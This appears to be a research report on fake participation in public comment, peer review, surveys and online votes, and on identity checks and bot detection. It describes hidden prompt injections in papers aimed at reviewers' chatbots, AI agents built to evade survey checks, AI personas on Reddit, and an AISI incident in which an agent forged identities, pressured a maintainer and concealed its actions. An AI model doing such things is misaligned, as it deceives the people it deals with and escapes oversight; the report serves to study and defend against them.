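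An author can hide instructions in a paper without spending money or using AI, but they work only if a reviewer uses AI. If 21% of reviews came straight from a chatbot, and reviewers behaved independently, about 61% of papers with four reviewers would get at least one such review. That is an upper limit on how often a hidden instruction could work through those reviews, because the reviewer must also upload the full file and the chatbot must follow the instruction.

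Nobody has shown that any of the 17 papers benefited. Keuper's *Prompt Injection Attacks on LLM Generated Reviews of Scientific Publications* (2025) found that simple hidden instructions could make a chatbot recommend acceptance every time. But many of the models he tested recommended accepting more than 95% of papers even without hidden instructions, so an attacker had little to gain.

The ICML 2026 organisers used the same technique to catch reviewers. They hid instructions in the submitted papers that told any chatbot to include particular phrases in its review, then looked for those phrases in reviews by people who had agreed not to use AI. In March 2026 they rejected nearly 500 papers whose authors included a reviewer caught this way. This is good evidence that hidden instructions reach real reviewers' chatbots, but it doesn't show how often they would raise a score.

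### Comments sent in other people's names

The largest known case of fake public comments is from 2017, before chatbots. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC) received more than 22 million comments on its proposal to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic alike. The New York Attorney General's office traced the comments and concluded in *Fake Comments* (2021) that nearly 18 million were fake.

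Broadband companies funded a campaign in favour of repeal, which paid marketing firms to recruit supporters. Several firms attached people's names to comments without asking them. The campaign spent $4.2 million and got more than 8.5 million fake comments, or about 50 cents each. The Attorney General found no evidence that the broadband companies knew of the fraud. A 19-year-old college student used simple software to submit 7.7 million comments against repeal under invented names.

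Some of the fake comments sent to the Federal Communications Commission in 2017 about repealing its net neutrality rule were easy to find. People discovered comments under their own names that they had never written, and the data scientist Jeff Kao identified more than a million that software had generated by swapping phrases in one template. The commission repealed the rule in December 2017, as its chairman had proposed before the comments arrived, so the fakes probably changed little.

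*Deepfake Bot Submissions to Federal Public Comment Websites Cannot Be Distinguished from Human Submissions* (2019) describes how, two years later, Harvard student Max Weiss tested whether a language model could avoid the repetition that Kao had found. Weiss trained GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, on comments about health policy, then used a program to submit the comments it generated to a federal consultation on Idaho's Medicaid scheme, which provides health insurance for people on low incomes. The website accepted 1,001 of them in four days, more than half of the 1,810 comments it received. Weiss then told the agency and withdrew them. When he showed 108 paid participants a mix of real and generated comments, they classified about half correctly, no better than guessing.

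### The emails to the South Coast air regulator

California's South Coast Air Quality Management District controls air pollution in Orange County and large parts of Los Angeles, Riverside and San Bernardino counties. In June 2025 its board voted 7–5 against rules that would have added fees to new gas appliances, starting at $50 for a water heater and $100 for a furnace. Before the vote the district had received more than 20,000 emails opposing the rules. Press coverage has presented this as the first case in which AI-written comments defeated a regulation, but the records support a weaker claim.

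The Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026) describes how reporters used public records to trace the emails, which were sent through CiviClick, a Washington, D.C., company that calls itself an "AI-powered grassroots advocacy platform". Matt Klink, a public affairs consultant, took credit for the campaign but has not answered questions about who paid for it.

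The origin of the emails is well documented, but their authenticity is much less clear. The volume was unusual, since a typical agenda item attracts a handful of comments. Staff examined the emails' language and metadata and then wrote to about 175 of the senders, according to Planning Magazine's *Your Online Public Engagement is Under Attack from AI*. Of the five who replied, two confirmed that they had sent a message and three said they knew nothing about it. CiviClick's chief executive, Chazz Clevinger, suggested that those three might have forgotten.

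Three denials in five replies are weak evidence of how many of the 20,000 emails were false. Even if the five were a random sample of the senders, the result would be compatible with a false share of about 15% to 95%. They probably were not, because 170 people did not reply and the staff may have written to the most suspicious addresses. The district said it had too few answers to draw a conclusion.

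The number of emails alone doesn't show whether they were genuine either. Clevinger says the company contacted more than half a million people from its own database. If so, 20,000 genuine emails would mean that at most one person in 25 responded.

The evidence that AI wrote the emails is even weaker. *AI-Generated Comments Swayed California Air Decision*, GovTech's reprint of an early version of the newspaper's article, acknowledged that nobody knew how the campaign had used AI. Clevinger told the newspaper after publication that AI had not written these letters, though clients use it for other campaigns and for tasks such as describing a campaign page. He would not explain how the company had produced the messages, citing confidentiality agreements. The district has not concluded that AI wrote them. Someone could have attached 20,000 names to a few standard letters without AI, as the marketing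 firms did in 2017.

People inside the agency told the newspaper that the emails almost certainly influenced the board. The district's spokeswoman would not comment, and the board was also under other pressure. A US attorney appointed by President Trump had threatened to sue over any ban or penalty on gas appliances, and in 2023 a federal appeals court had struck down Berkeley's ban on gas in new buildings. Klink says almost 40 local governments opposed the rules, and about 250 people joined the board meeting to argue for or against them. An effect is plausible because two members could have reversed the result by changing their votes, but no board member has attributed their vote to the emails.

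### The Bay Area letters and similar campaigns

A smaller campaign in northern California came to light before the final vote. In 2023 the Bay Area Air District adopted a rule to gradually replace gas water heaters with models that emit no nitrogen oxides. While the district was preparing to apply the rule, it received letters that complained about the cost and asked for more economic studies. *Chevron Gave $150K to Bay Area Group Accused of Using AI* (Green, 2026) reports that a software company that uses AI sent at least 85 of the letters and that the Bay Area Council, a business group, paid the company.

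The San Francisco Chronicle exposed the campaign by asking the people named on the letters whether they had written them. Ten said they had not, and one called the letter forged, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California lawmakers crack down on AI used in public comment* (2026). The campaign ran on a platform called Speak4, which advertises custom letters produced with AI. The Council denies that it used AI here. Ten denials among at least 85 letters are stronger evidence of forgery than three among 20,000, but they don't show what software wrote the text.

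Green found that the oil company Chevron gave the Council about $150,000 in the second quarter of 2026. The Chronicle had published its findings by 1 April, when the Los Angeles Times opinion article *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026) discussed them. The payment therefore doesn't show that Chevron funded the letters, though it could have supported the Council's later lobbying. The Council did not answer questions about the payment's purpose.

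District staff recommended in spring 2026 that the board delay the rule by a year, and the Council claimed victory. On 4 November the board kept the rule but moved its start to January 2028 and gave more leeway to low-income households and homes where installation is difficult. The Sierra Club, an environmental group that campaigned for the rule, called the final vote a victory in *A Breath of Fresh Air. Bay Area Residents Win Again* (2026). Opponents did get a later start date, but nobody has shown that the letters were the reason.

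The Sierra Club's own campaign shows why volume and organisation are poor signs of fraud. The group reports 9,394 petition signatures, 1,262 personalised messages and 10,000 phone calls to board members. If the people named in those messages agreed to them, this is ordinary advocacy, whatever software the organisers used. The Bay Area letters were forgeries because some of the people named in them had not agreed.

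Reports from elsewhere offer less evidence. In September 2025, county commissioners in North Carolina received a series of similar emails supporting a gas pipeline and suspected a coordinated campaign. The campaign had used CiviClick, and some of the people named said they knew nothing about the messages. In August 2026, SEJ, a journalists' organisation, carried *Ohio Grapples With Fake Comments On Clean Energy* (2026), a summary of apparently fake comments against renewable energy. The summary does not mention AI.

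Planning Magazine also describes a British service that uses AI to help people object to housing developments and can send one person's objection to every project under review. The objectors use their real identities, but an official who counts objections would still get a distorted picture, because one person's general dislike of building would appear as a separate local complaint in each town.

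Several state legislators asked the Attorney General to investigate the Californian cases, according to Sierra Club's *California lawmakers urge Attorney General to investigate AI astroturf campaign* (2026). In August 2026 the legislature passed a bill that forbids knowingly using AI to pretend that a real person has contacted a government agency. Both campaigns deny using AI, and nobody has proved that they did so far. A prosecutor applying such a rule to similar letters would first have to prove that AI was involved.

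### Undisclosed AI accounts on Reddit

In the clearest case of AI posing as ordinary people in a public discussion, University of Zurich researchers ran an experiment on r/changemyview, a Reddit forum with nearly four million members. People there post an opinion, invite others to argue against it, and award a "delta" to comments that change their mind. Between November 2024 and March 2025, the researchers used AI to write more than 1,700 comments and posted them through accounts that claimed to be ordinary users.

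Some accounts used invented identities, including a male rape survivor, a trauma counsellor and a Black man who opposed the Black Lives Matter movement. For some comments, the researchers also had a language model guess the original poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics from earlier posts, so that the reply could appeal to that person. They say they checked each comment before it went up.

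The researchers claimed in a draft summary that the AI comments earned deltas three to six times as often as comments by people. The accounts were sockpuppets under this report's definition, and the deltas were persuaded votes. The experiment needed AI because its purpose was to measure AI, but a person could have invented the same histories.

The size of the effect is in doubt for several reasons. The researchers never published a full paper, so no independent reviewers have examined the data. They assigned posts at random to different kinds of AI comment, but took the human rate from ordinary users, who choose which posts to answer and when. An AI posing as a trauma counsellor may also persuade readers because they trust its claimed experience, in which case the result reflects the false identity as much as the argument. Finally, a delta records only what someone said on the day, and the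 laboratory studies by Hackenburg and colleagues found that most of the change in attitudes after a conversation with AI faded within months.

The moderators learned of the experiment only after it had ended, when the researchers disclosed it as their ethics approval required. The moderators made it public on 26 April 2025 and complained to the university. The university's ethics commission had warned in 2024 that the project would be exceptionally challenging, and had given the researchers non-binding advice to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules.

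The commission formally warned the lead researcher, but the university at first told the moderators that suppressing the results would be out of proportion to the harm. Reddit's chief legal officer called the experiment improper and highly unethical and threatened legal action. The researchers then decided not to publish, and the university said the commission would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

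### Invented supporters for a software change

In July 2026, during a security test at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates advanced AI models, an AI agent created false identities without being asked to. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, the agent ran on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and was trying to solve an assigned challenge when it proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project maintained by volunteers.

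Such a change needs a maintainer's approval. The agent researched the project's maintainers, created several fake identities and used them to pressure one maintainer to accept the code. When someone publicly challenged the proposal, the agent edited its earlier activity to look harmless and considered starting again under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code.

AISI's security staff noticed unusual data leaving the test system on 28 July and stopped all the runs within an hour. They found unauthorised actions in 10 of 122 runs, and most were part of this effort. They have found no resulting harm.

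AISI had given the agent internet access and switched off some of the developer's safety filters, so the case is weak evidence of how often a model would do this in normal use. AISI is also unsure whether the agent believed it was dealing with real people. The account comes from AISI itself, which plans an independent review by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and declined interview requests from Scientific American.

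In 2022 several accounts with little other history pressed the maintainer of XZ Utils, a widely used compression program, to share control of it. A newcomer gained his trust and later hid a back door in the software. An engineer discovered it in March 2024 because logging in to his computer took about half a second longer than it should have. Nobody has reported that the attackers used AI.

### What exposed the cases

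| Case | Role of AI | What exposed it |
|---|---|---|
| Moon's reviews, 2012 | None | Reviews that arrived within a day |
| FCC comments, 2017 | None | Repeated wording and people who found their names |
| Weiss's test, 2019 | Wrote the comments | Weiss told the agency |
| XZ Utils, 2022–2024 | None reported | A slow login |
| OpenReview profiles, 2024–2025 | None reported | Staff investigations |
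| Reddit accounts, 2024–2025 | Wrote the comments | The researchers told the moderators |
| South Coast emails, 2025 | Denied | Unusual volume and queries to senders |
| Hidden instructions, 2025 | The reviewer's chatbot was the target | A newspaper's search of manuscripts |
| Bay Area letters, 2026 | Denied | Reporters asked the people named |
| Software maintainer, 2026 | Ran the false identities | A maintainer's suspicion and a security alert |

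In nearly all of these cases, someone accepted a name, an email address or a life story without contacting the person behind it. Asking that person was often enough to expose the fraud, as in both Californian cases, where the letters carried the names of real residents who could deny writing them.

Investigators therefore mostly find campaigns that use real people's names, repeat their wording or operate at very large scale. If a campaign invented a few dozen people and gave each a different writing style, nobody would complain of being impersonated and investigators would have no repeated text to search for. The college student's 7.7 million comments did not impersonate anyone either, but they were detected because there were so many. Language models make it easy to vary the wording, so as more campaigns use AI, the number of detected cases could fall while the true number rises.

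The tests by Weiss and the Zurich group are useful because the researchers knew how many fakes they had planted. All 1,001 of Weiss's comments went through, and he had to report them himself. The Zurich accounts ran for four months. Reddit said it had detected many of them, but the moderators did not learn of the experiment from Reddit. Both tests were small, and neither targeted a site that was looking hard for fakes, but they suggest that counts of detected cases leave out a large share of fakes.

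Counts of AI cases can also be too high. Reporters and campaigners called the South Coast emails AI-generated largely because the company that sent them advertises AI. As more advocacy software includes a writing assistant, that label will apply to almost any organised campaign, even when everyone named agreed to take part.

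## Tests of identity checks and bot detection

In most of the documented cases, the fakes got in because nobody checked who was behind a name or an account. Operators can look for signs of automation or ask for evidence that each account belongs to one real person. Researchers have tested bot detection on people they met in person, so they can estimate its error rate, at least in online surveys. In the most careful trial, ready-made AI agents working alone never got through, but an agent whose designer knew the checks in advance always did. There is less experimental evidence on identity checks. They limit how many accounts an attacker can collect, but not what the owner of a genuine account does with it.

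### Attention checks

Much of the testing comes from online surveys, because survey companies, like voting sites, need each response to come from a separate, real person. A traditional safeguard is the attention check, a question with an obvious right answer that catches people who aren't reading. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* points out that researchers designed these checks to catch careless humans, but language models follow instructions very reliably.

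Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built an AI program that passed 99.8% of the attention checks it was given. The program gives a language model, OpenAI's o4-mini, an invented person's age, sex, race, education, income, home state and politics. It also gives the model its earlier answers so that later ones stay consistent. Westwood ran 20 attention checks on each of 300 invented people, and the program failed 10 of the 6,000 checks.

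Some surveys take the opposite approach and use "reverse shibboleths", tasks that are easy for AI but hard for most people, such as reciting the US Constitution. Westwood's program declined 97.7% of them because it had instructions to imitate human limits. On a question that required humans to type 17 and language models to type the first five digits of pi, it typed 17 every time.

Westwood added one sentence to an AI program's instructions, telling it never to answer in a way that was negative toward China, and the share of its answers naming China as America's main military rival fell from 86.3% to 11.7%. He also calculated that adding between 10 and 52 fake respondents could have changed the leader in national polls from the last week of the 2024 US presidential campaign. Each poll had about 1,600 respondents, so a one-point lead was about 16 people, and 17 added supporters of the trailing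 candidate would reverse it.

The 99.8% figure is based on the program's answers and is weak evidence of how it behaves on a website. To save time, Westwood generated the answers for his experiments without going through the survey site. He also built software that imitates mouse movements, reading times and typing errors, and documented one complete run. To prevent misuse, he withheld the scripts that submit the answers, so outsiders can check the answers but can't test whether the software evades bot detection.

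People can commit this kind of fraud by passing attention checks by hand, but AI makes it much cheaper. Westwood estimates the cost with AI at about 5 cents a survey, while a typical survey pays $1.50.

### Checks on behaviour

Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, tested behaviour as well as answers. They put 12 checks into one survey and gave it to 211 people in person, to users of seven online survey platforms, and to AI agents, meaning programs that operate a web browser by themselves. Some agents were commercial products, and independent experts built others to avoid detection.

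Seven of the 12 checks were of little use, because AI agents passed them nearly as often as people did, or because people failed them more than 16% of the time. The other five were:

- typing metrics, which flag text that appears too fast, too evenly or with too few keystrokes
- a reverse shibboleth in several parts
- two hidden instructions, in transparent text that an agent reads and a person doesn't see, asking for an unlikely answer
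- reCAPTCHA v3, which scores a visitor's behaviour in the background without showing a puzzle.

| Who took the survey | Flagged by typing metrics | Flagged by any of the five |
|---|---|---|
| People tested in person | 0.0% | 2.4% |
| Users of Prolific | 1.5% | 6.0% |
| Users of CloudResearch Connect | 5.4% | 10.8% |
| Users of Qualtrics' panel | 11.8% | 19.6% |
| Users of Amazon's Mechanical Turk (MTurk) | 37.0% | 41.0% |
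| Commercial agents working alone | 100% | 100% |
| ChatGPT Atlas with a person's help | 63.3% | 66.7% |
| Experts' agents, checks unknown to the designer | 100% | 100% |
| Expert's agent, checks known to the designer | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The last agent faced only four of the five checks, because its designer did not try to get past reCAPTCHA, which would have broken the terms of service. It took 22.5 minutes on average, compared with 8.2 for people, and cost $6.23 per survey, while each survey paid $1. Zhang and colleagues conclude that nobody could make money this way.

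The agent's cost deters survey fraud more than vote manipulation, because someone who wants to lower the ranking of a rival's model or publish a misleading note isn't motivated by the $1 payment. The simulated attack on Community Notes took about ten ratings. If each rating cost as much as this agent's survey, the attack would cost about $62.

The typing test, the best of the five, also has little typing to analyse on many voting sites, since rating a note takes only a few clicks. Visitors to a leaderboard do type a question, but reviewers and people who send comments to a government often write in a separate file and paste the result. Hidden instructions transfer more easily to these settings, and ICML's organisers have already used them to catch reviewers who relied on chatbots.

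When bots are rare, even a low error rate can mean that most flagged accounts belong to people. Suppose a site has 10,000 accounts, of which 100 belong to bots, and that the five checks catch every bot and wrongly flag 2.4% of people. They would flag 100 bots and about 238 people, so about seven in ten flags would be false. A site could reasonably respond to a flag by asking for further evidence or giving a vote less weight, but banning everyone flagged would mostly punish honest users. Some false flags may be predictable, since a blind person's screen reader might read the hidden instruction aloud and someone who dictates text will produce few keystrokes.

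There is less evidence that visible CAPTCHAs work. The pilot study in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research* (2025) raised suspicions of AI use, so the researchers added two reCAPTCHA checkpoints, where respondents tick a box and sometimes solve a puzzle. Only 0.2% failed them. This could mean either that the survey had hardly any bots or that its bots could solve the test. In both cases, a person who has a chatbot write their answers would still pass.

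Zhang and colleagues advise researchers to vary their checks and keep inventing new ones, because only the designer who knew the checks got past them. An operator that publishes its whole defence for outsiders to audit gives up the advantage of secrecy.

### How many respondents are bots

Estimates of how many survey-takers are AI agents differ, and several of the people making them have a stake in the answer. Zhang and colleagues' figures include some false alarms. If the checks catch every agent and wrongly flag 2.4% of people, and x is the share of agents on a platform, then

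share flagged = x + 0.024 × (1 − x)

which gives about 4% for Prolific and 40% for MTurk. The true share of agents could be lower, because people at home may paste text or look up answers, which the supervised group had no chance to do. It could be higher if some agents escaped all five checks. Prolific's 6.0% was statistically indistinguishable from the 2.4% among people tested in person.

Prolific's own research gives a lower figure. According to Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?*, a preprint funded by the company reports that its detector flagged fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies, but 16% of 400 responses from MTurk. The detector had correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by chatbots and all 124 completed by people, but with so few human surveys, its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 2.4%. Westwood, who declined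 to collaborate on the study, objected that outsiders cannot examine the detector and that Prolific profits from a reassuring result.

Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, argue that Westwood and others conflate three things: a person who uses a chatbot for some answers, an agent that completes a survey after a person gives it the link, and an agent that keeps an account on a survey platform without human help. Westwood's experiments concern the second. An agent of the third kind would also have to build up a believable history and get past the platform's checks on devices and behaviour. PNAS, which had published Westwood's study, rejected the reply. One of its authors works for Prolific and another used to advise the company, but the distinction is sound. It also applies to votes, because an agent can answer like a rater much more easily than it can keep up a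 rater's account for six months.

Many suspected bots are people. The Association for Psychological Science's *The Biggest Threat to Online Data Collection Is Humans, Not Bots* describes how Leib Litman, a co-founder of CloudResearch, investigated MTurk accounts with a record of poor data. When shown pictures of objects such as an eggplant, 96% of the suspect respondents used the Indian English name ("brinjal"). In video interviews, his team met people abroad who spoke little English and took surveys for the money. Litman sells survey samples, so he benefits if bots are a minor problem.

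A false alarm in 2026 shows why a bot-detection test needs a comparison group of verified humans. Unusual patterns in response times led Van der Stigchel and colleagues to suspect that bots had entered one of their studies. A reply, *Online behavioral studies are safe for now*, argued that such patterns do not imply bots. In *Online behavioral studies are vulnerable to agentic AI*, Van der Stigchel's team conceded that their markers were insufficient, but they still consider online behavioral studies vulnerable.

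### AI-text detectors

An AI-text detector is software that scores a text using statistical differences it has learned between human and machine writing. Readers do poorly when they try to tell the two apart by eye. *Increasing Rigor in Online Health Surveys Through the Reduction of Fraudulent Data* cites a study in which AI-written texts were recognised only 40.45% of the time, and readers in Weiss's 2019 study did no better than guessing. Neither result covers the latest detection software.

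Even an accurate detector makes many mistakes at the scale of a large conference. ICLR 2026 had about 60,000 reviews that Pangram did not classify as entirely AI-generated. If a detector wrongly flagged 1% of human writing, a rate assumed here for illustration, it would falsely flag about 600 of those reviews. People can evade detectors by editing the text by hand or running it through an obfuscation service, which rewrites AI text to hide its origin. *Detecting the corruption of online questionnaires by artificial intelligence* included such services in a comparison of human readers and automatic detectors.

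As with the AI-written peer reviews, correctly detecting AI text doesn't show who formed the opinion, and some uses of AI help are legitimate. Schroeder and colleagues count disclosed help with a foreign language among the benefits AI could bring to civic life. Detectors are therefore better suited to estimating how much AI text a system receives than to deciding which votes to discard.

### Detecting accounts that act together

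A detector of coordinated accounts looks for groups whose behaviour would be improbable if they were independent, and ignores the quality of any single account. Suppose 1,000 raters each pick 50 notes at random from 10,000. Any two will usually have no note in common, and the chance that they share five or more is about five in a million. But 1,000 raters make almost 500,000 pairs, so about two pairs would overlap that much by chance. An operator therefore has to raise the threshold for flagging a pair as the site grows.

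Real users don't choose at random, either. They see the same trending posts and follow the same campaigners, and their activity comes in bursts. Schroeder and colleagues acknowledge that it is difficult to tell a malicious swarm from a genuine grassroots campaign. Mistaking a campaign for a swarm harms people who organise openly, such as members of an environmental group who all write in the same week.

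The method doesn't require judging what is true, and it works on human-run sockpuppets as well as AI accounts. An attacker can evade it by varying the accounts' wording and timing, or by using each group of accounts only once. Language models make both easier.

Some evidence suggests that AI accounts still leave traces. Orlando, Saeedi and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Coordinated Behaviors in Networked LLM Agents*, simulated a social network in which language models played 40 ordinary users and 10 campaigners promoting a political candidate and a hashtag. In one version the campaigners knew only the goal, in another they also knew who their teammates were, and in a third they met every five rounds to agree on a strategy. The more they knew, the more similar their posts became and the more closely they synchronised their re-sharing. Knowing their teammates produced almost as much coordination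 as the strategy meetings.

Existing detectors look for these patterns, which is mildly encouraging. But nobody had asked the campaigners to hide, and the researchers measured coordination within a group they had created themselves, which is much easier than finding ten unknown accounts among millions.

### Email, phone numbers and documents

Email checks did not stop the 94 false reviewer profiles at OpenReview. A phone check costs an attacker only a little more, about $3 a month per number in the estimate for Community Notes. Both checks place little burden on honest users who already have a mailbox and a phone, but they exclude people who don't.

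Checks on official documents compare a passport or driving licence with its holder, often through a photograph. Westwood mentions the technology that adult websites use to verify age and Uber uses to verify drivers. He notes that these checks raise privacy concerns, especially in surveys on sensitive subjects, and face technical obstacles, and that someone other than the person who passed the check could complete the survey.

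Differences between platforms offer indirect evidence that checks at enrolment help. Zhang and colleagues report that the platforms with few flagged respondents, such as Prolific, have enrolment procedures that seem to prevent anyone from launching agents at scale. By contrast, *Safeguarding Data Integrity in Online Podiatry Research* describes a survey with a link that anyone could open, launched in September 2025. The researchers expected about 60 responses and had 32 after three weeks. In the fourth week the number jumped to 2,334, and they suspected that AI had generated most of them. Platforms also differ in pay and in who uses them, so enrolment checks may explain only part of the gap.

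Enrolment checks don't stop a verified person from letting a chatbot answer. *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* notes that Prolific advertises "100% human, ID-checked participants", but 45% of the Prolific users in the pilot study copied or pasted text on a page with an open-ended question. Copying isn't proof of AI use, but the researchers considered some of the answers obviously machine-written.

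### One person, one account, without a name

Document checks tell a website who its users are, which is more than a vote requires. A leaderboard needs to know only that no two of its accounts belong to the same person. In 2024 Adler, Hitzig and colleagues proposed a general way to show this in *Personhood Credentials*. An issuer gives each person at most one credential, and the holder can use it on many websites without the sites or the issuer being able to connect the visits. The details vary between systems, but a typical design works like this:

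1. The issuer checks that an applicant is a living person who has not enrolled before, for example by scanning their irises or inspecting a passport.
2. The applicant's phone generates a long secret number, s. It sends the issuer a scrambled version, from which nobody can work out s, and the issuer adds this version to a list of enrolled people.
3. When the holder joins a website, the phone calculates a code from the secret and the website's name: code = H(s, website). H is a hash function, which always gives the same output for the same input and cannot be run backwards.
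4. The phone sends the website the code and a zero-knowledge proof, a calculation that convinces the recipient that a statement is true and reveals nothing else. The statement here is that the code comes from a secret whose scrambled version is on the list. The proof does not reveal which entry it is.
5. The website checks the proof and looks for the code among its existing accounts. If it finds the code, it refuses to open a second account.

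Suppose Ana's phone produces the code 7F3A for a leaderboard and C219 for a fact-checking site. If she tries to open a second account on the leaderboard, her phone produces 7F3A again. She can't use a different secret, because its scrambled version isn't on the list and the proof would fail. If the two sites compare their records, they see two unrelated codes.

The guarantee fails if a dishonest or careless issuer adds invented people to the list, because the proofs would hide the fakes just as they hide Ana. If a site accepts several issuers, one person may be able to get a credential from each. Replacing the secret after losing a phone would give the owner a new code, and so a second account, on every site. The cryptography protects only the codes, so an internet address or a distinctive writing style can still connect Ana's accounts.

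The largest system of this kind is World, which enrols people by scanning their irises with a device called the Orb. Sam Altman, who heads OpenAI, co-founded the company behind it, Tools for Humanity. Biometric Update's *World raises $52.5M as investors back proof-of-human infrastructure for AI* reports that Orbs have verified nearly 18 million people in 160 countries and that the network has processed more than 475 million proofs. A recent upgrade added account recovery. *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs* (McConvey, 2026) describes a toolkit that lets developers build zero-knowledge proofs into mobile apps, for instance to check a user's age.

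These figures show that the technology runs at scale, but not how often people enrol twice or give their credential to someone else. World's named partners include Zoom, DocuSign and Tinder, so its main uses so far are in communication, business and dating. These uses don't test how it would withstand an attack on a public vote. Eighteen million people are about 0.2% of the world's population, so a voting site that required a World ID today would turn almost everyone away.

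### Rented accounts, bribed users and AI delegates

If each account requires a personhood credential, an attacker has to pay for a person's cooperation instead of a phone number. Rate limits and random sampling of raters also work better when an attacker can't multiply accounts. To carry out the simulated attack on first place in the leaderboard, the attacker would have to recruit 2,060 people, any of whom might reveal the scheme, instead of opening 2,060 accounts. At a hypothetical $20 a person, recruiting them would cost about $41,000.

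Identity checks would probably do less to stop small attacks. An attacker might need ten people to publish a single misleading note, and could recruit friends or pay $200 at the same price per person. In a collusion ring of 20 scientists, every member is a real person entitled to a credential.

People already trade verified accounts. Litman found Facebook posts buying and selling MTurk worker identities. Schroeder and colleagues suggest repeating the verification from time to time, which would catch thieves and buyers who cannot reach the original owner. It would not catch renters, because the owner is still available and has a reason to pass the check. Bribery is even harder to detect, because the account's real owner casts the vote.

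The credential also doesn't show who made the judgement. Biometric Update's *World shifts from crypto identity experiment to enterprise proof-of-humanity* describes World's AgentKit, launched in March 2026, which lets AI agents operate on behalf of verified humans. Singal (2026), in *World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents*, reports that the company was offering agent verification to banks by October. This proof suits a bank, which wants to know which customer an agent represents, or at least that there is one, but on a leaderboard it would certify a vote that no person had considered.

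A site could refuse agents that identify themselves, but an agent that works through its owner's browser doesn't have to identify itself. Voters who use agents can also harm a vote without meaning to. Suppose 101 voters each pick the better of two answers 60% of the time, independently of one another. The majority is then right about 98% of the time. If all 101 let the same chatbot decide, and it is also right 60% of the time, the majority is right only 60% of the time, even though the site still counts 101 people.

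### Vetting reviewers

Peer review has an advantage over other voting systems because a reviewer is supposed to have a public record of earlier work, but it is hard to connect that record to the person. Shah and colleagues consider verified, internationally recognised proof of identity practically unfeasible for reviewers at present, and propose weaker checks.

| Check | Whom it should stop | Who could still get through |
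|---|---|---|
| Same email or account for earlier papers and for reviews | An impostor with a new address | Someone who takes over the real account |
| ORCID login that matches earlier papers | An impostor who claims another person's papers | An impostor of someone whose papers carry no ORCID |
| Vouching by an established researcher | A stranger | A ring whose members vouch for each other |
| Scrutiny of profiles created just before a deadline | A late impostor | An impostor who signs up months earlier |
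| University monitoring of email aliases | Someone who creates an address in a colleague's name | An accomplice at a university that doesn't check |

ORCID is a free service that gives researchers a permanent number. It doesn't verify their identities or prevent them from registering twice, so a login proves nothing by itself. ORCID helps only if publishers attach these numbers to papers at publication, and Shah and colleagues say that computer science would have to use ORCID much more widely for this to work.

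How well vouching works depends on what happens to sponsors when their protégés cheat. The preprint site arXiv requires some new authors to get an endorsement from an established one, and Shah and colleagues want penalties that spread through the network to reach sponsors too. A ring could still admit its own members, but each endorsement would leave a record, so investigators who exposed one member could trace the others. However, such penalties may make honest researchers reluctant to vouch for people they don't know well, which would hurt newcomers without connections.

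Linking past papers to an email address causes similar trouble for people who have changed jobs and lost their old address. Requiring a university address would fail because a surprising number of suitable reviewers have none, others prefer not to use theirs, and no agreed list says which institutions to trust. Shah and colleagues also suggest comparing internet addresses and browser characteristics, removing duplicate profiles, and making profiles public so that colleagues can report impostors.

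Shah and colleagues report that OpenReview has adopted several of these recommendations, but they don't say which ones, how many impostors the measures have stopped, or how many honest reviewers they have delayed. All of the checks can be defeated without AI, and none would stop a real scientist who agrees to favour a friend's paper.

### Proposals against AI swarms

Schroeder and colleagues consider campaigns in which thousands of AI personas cooperate across websites. They aim to make such campaigns more expensive and easier to discover, but don't expect to prevent them completely.

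The article recommends that platforms continuously run detectors of improbable coordination and submit them to public audits. It favours this over judging content because platforms and governments would not have to decide what is true. Attackers would adapt, for example by training their accounts to imitate the statistics of genuine campaigns, so the article also recommends testing detectors on simulated networks that contain AI agents. Users could also switch on an "AI shield" that labels or hides posts likely to come from a swarm. Feedback from these shields could serve as an early warning, though a swarm could corrupt it by reporting honest opponents as fakes.

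The article's preferred identity measures are verified accounts that may post anonymously, periodic checks for hijacked accounts, and small subscription fees. At $1 a month each, the 2,060 accounts in the leaderboard attack would cost an extra $2,060 a month, which might stop a spammer but not a company with a product to promote.

The broadest proposal is an "AI Influence Observatory", a network of universities, charities and international bodies that would collect evidence in a standard form and publish verified reports of incidents, on which regulators could base penalties. This would help because the evidence in documented cases often came from one newspaper or from the operator of the affected site. However, the observatory would need data that platforms have little reason to share. Schroeder and colleagues note that fake accounts can inflate the engagement figures on which platforms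 earn money, so they call for mandatory transparency, audited counts of bot traffic and commercial penalties such as removal from app stores.

The article reports no trial of any of these measures. Coordination detectors exist, and the building blocks of anonymous verification are in use, but the article doesn't show that either works against adaptive AI swarms. AI shields and the observatory are proposals without a working example. The article gives the most warnings about its suggestion that clearly labelled "defensive" AI agents could answer manipulative campaigns, since a government could use the same tools to suppress dissent.

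### Privacy, exclusion and anonymity

Supporters of stronger verification argue that anonymous votes are worthless if one person can cast a thousand. Schroeder and colleagues call stronger provenance, meaning reliable signals of who or what is behind an account, one of the most promising ways to make mass manipulation harder. They also warn that, without verification, AI swarms could harass politicians, journalists or academics until their targets withdraw from public life. A well-designed credential also reveals less about a user than the phone number or passport that many sites already request.

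Opponents of identity checks have three main objections, and Schroeder and colleagues accept the substance of all of them. Millions of people online have no official identification. Biometric data create privacy risks, and if someone's iris data leak, they can't change their eyes as they would a password. Rules that require real names endanger dissidents and whistleblowers. Regulators in Spain, Germany, Brazil, Hong Kong, Portugal, Kenya and South Korea have opposed World's iris scanning.

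The two sides disagree mainly about whether the anonymity would hold up in practice. The mathematics can keep a website from learning a user's name, but a government could still press the issuer to refuse or withdraw credentials. Someone who fears their own government has little reason to trust an issuer that the government can control. Using several independent issuers would reduce this danger, but it would also let some people hold more than one credential.

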